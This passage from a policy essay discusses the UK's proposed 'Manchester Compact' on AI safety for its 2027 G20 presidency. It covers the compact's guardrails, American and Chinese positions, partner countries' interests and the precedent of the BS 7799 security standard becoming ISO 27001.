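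The Paris Call, issued seven weeks later, cited that appeal as groundwork but left out its demand for mandatory testing. The most likely reason is that the governments now wanted the developers to sign. The developers' participation makes a declaration more useful if they keep their word, but it also gives them a say in how much they promise.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to achieve more through the G20. The United States hands over the presidency in Miami in December 2026, and he will host the leaders in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He announced the idea in September, when he told reporters that Britain's relationships with the EU, the US and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

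On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and set out four "guardrails" for it. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami meeting. The guardrails are broad, so somebody has to turn them into things that a tester can measure or a company can be seen to do. Standards could do part of that job:

| Guardrail | What a standard could define | What governments would still have to settle |
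|---|---|---|
| People control AI and can step in | How to test whether operators can stop an agent | What happens to a model that fails |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident and how fast to report it | Whether reporting is compulsory |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Which tests to run and under what conditions | Who gets access to unreleased models |
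| AI serves good ends and stays away from bad actors | How to check customers and test safeguards | Who counts as a bad actor |

The last row is probably the hardest to agree on. The United States and China could share a definition of an incident, but each regards some of the other's institutions as bad actors.

Burnham also opened the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A government with no testers of its own could gain a great deal, but how much depends partly on the secret terms of the institute's access agreements with developers. If those terms stop the institute from sharing what it learns, it could offer other countries its methods and staff but not its most valuable findings. Testing for other countries would also take time from a technical staff of little more than 100.

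Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report of an analysis by Politico, describes Burnham as hoping to follow Gordon Brown's example. Brown chaired the G20 in 2009, after the financial crisis, and used the role to strengthen financial regulation. His London summit created the Financial Stability Board, which has no legal power over its members but coordinates rules that many of them have put into law.

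Brown had several advantages that Burnham lacks. Banks had already failed, most rich economies were in recession, and the US government wanted tighter rules too. National regulators already had power over their banks, so they could carry out what the leaders agreed. Burnham is asking governments to act before a comparable disaster, and the UK has no frontier AI law it could use to carry out an agreement.

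Burnham may also be short of time. If the pace the institute has estimated holds, the hacking tasks that models can complete will become almost six times longer before the Manchester summit. The institute warned him in a letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

The UK has moved faster with companies than with governments. Two months after the King's meeting in Scotland, developers agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" on human-centred AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. Google's signature is a small success, since it had stayed out of the Paris Call. But these are further pledges from companies that have already made many.

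### American and Chinese consent

The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block an agreement. On 1 September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

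The American position may leave room for the compact. Washington objected to new institutions, and Burnham has started with technical standards that existing institutes could use. He has also chosen his words carefully. The transcript published by Byrne shows that when he asked for "guardrails" in November, he told MPs he was borrowing Trump's term. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings that it threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX".

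The administration is also divided. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI while still dealing with divisions at home. A divided government is easier to influence, but it may also reverse itself, as British testers found between September and October.

China's agreement matters because its developers produce many of the best open-weight models. In 2025 China proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai, so it has a rival plan for who should lead. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the US and China were moving further apart. China might accept a shared procedure for reporting incidents, but it is much less likely to let experts from a Five Eyes country into its laboratories.

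If the US or China refuses, the UK could go ahead with whoever is willing. The members could then agree on stricter terms because they would not have to satisfy Washington or Beijing, but they would lack the two governments best able to order the leading developers to comply. Stan notes that even non-binding wording can become a reference point for national governments, so American support might matter more to an agreement's effect than strict terms.

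### What the partners want for themselves

Several of the UK's most likely partners can't agree a joint AI law with it, because France, Germany, Finland and the Netherlands are in the EU, where the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. They can share tests and incident reports with the UK, but a common legal regime would require the UK to copy much of the EU's. That could be sensible, since developers already have to comply with the EU's rules, but it would be an odd way to gain an independent agenda, because the UK would have no vote on changes to those rules.

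Governments also compete to write the standards. CEPA describes "a cacophony" in which Japan leads a safety project for the G7 group of rich democracies, the EU hopes its Act will become the global benchmark, and a United Nations scientific panel has published its own principles. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a US-led standards forum, and Hassabis has supported an American standards body. A developer that has to satisfy American agencies anyway has good reason to prefer American-led standards to British-led ones.

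Japan and the UK, which both signed the Paris Call, have also joined an American-led group by signing the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an effort to stop unauthorised transfer or misuse of the technology. The two commitments are compatible as written, but if the United States decided that foreign safety testing was a leak risk, governments that had signed both would have to choose which mattered more.

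The UK has its own conflict of interest, since its early access to models is valuable partly because almost no other country has it. Narayan has boasted of this. When the US government cut off every foreigner from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the UK reportedly lobbied for its own exemption. The EU had been negotiating separately for access to Mythos. An ally that joins a British-led coalition might reasonably ask whether the UK would hold out for everybody next time or take a private deal. So far the private deal has worked better for the UK, since the October reversal restored British testing and nobody has reported that France or Japan got the same.

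The main limit on a coalition is that pooling findings does not give its members access to models. The AI Security Institute can share what it learned from a closed model only if the developer gave it access, and its partners rely on the same few developers and the same American government. All of them could lose access on the same day, as foreign users did in June. A coalition would offer more protection if a developer wanted to punish one institute for its criticism, because the others could publish the same criticism.

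Acting together might make the US government hesitate, since offending nine allies does more diplomatic damage than offending one, but nobody has tested this. In the meantime, the partners can make progress on open-weight models, because they can divide up the work, check one another's results and publish them without asking anyone's permission.

### A British standard that spread

The UK has exported a technical standard to larger countries before. In the early 1990s its trade department worked with companies on a code of practice for keeping information secure. The British Standards Institution published it as BS 7799 in 1995. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the code in 2000, and in 2005 it turned the second part of BS 7799, which auditors use to certify companies, into ISO 27001. OpenAI, Anthropic and large American cloud companies now hold ISO 27001 certificates.

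Customers began asking suppliers for a certificate without any treaty requiring it, and a company that had one could show it to all of them instead of answering each one's questions separately. British hospitals and Japanese banks could create the same demand for a standard AI test, particularly if their governments made it a condition of public contracts. The test could build on the institute's Inspect software, which many evaluators already use.

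The comparison works less well for the institute's most sensitive tests. An ISO auditor mostly examines a company's procedures, which Washington has little reason to hide from foreigners, whereas the institute wants access to unreleased models with their safeguards off. Customers also can't demand a test of a product they haven't heard of. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but the company can still be hacked. Similarly, a developer could follow every procedure in an AI standard and still release a dangerous model.

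AI tests also go out of date faster than general security advice. BS 7799 took ten years to become ISO 27001, but its advice was general and aged slowly. In about six months, OpenAI's models went from never completing the institute's hardest cyber test to completing it every time. An AI standard would therefore have to leave the choice of tests to a body that could replace them several times a year. The network of institutes is the most plausible candidate, because its members can agree on a new test without waiting for their leaders to meet.
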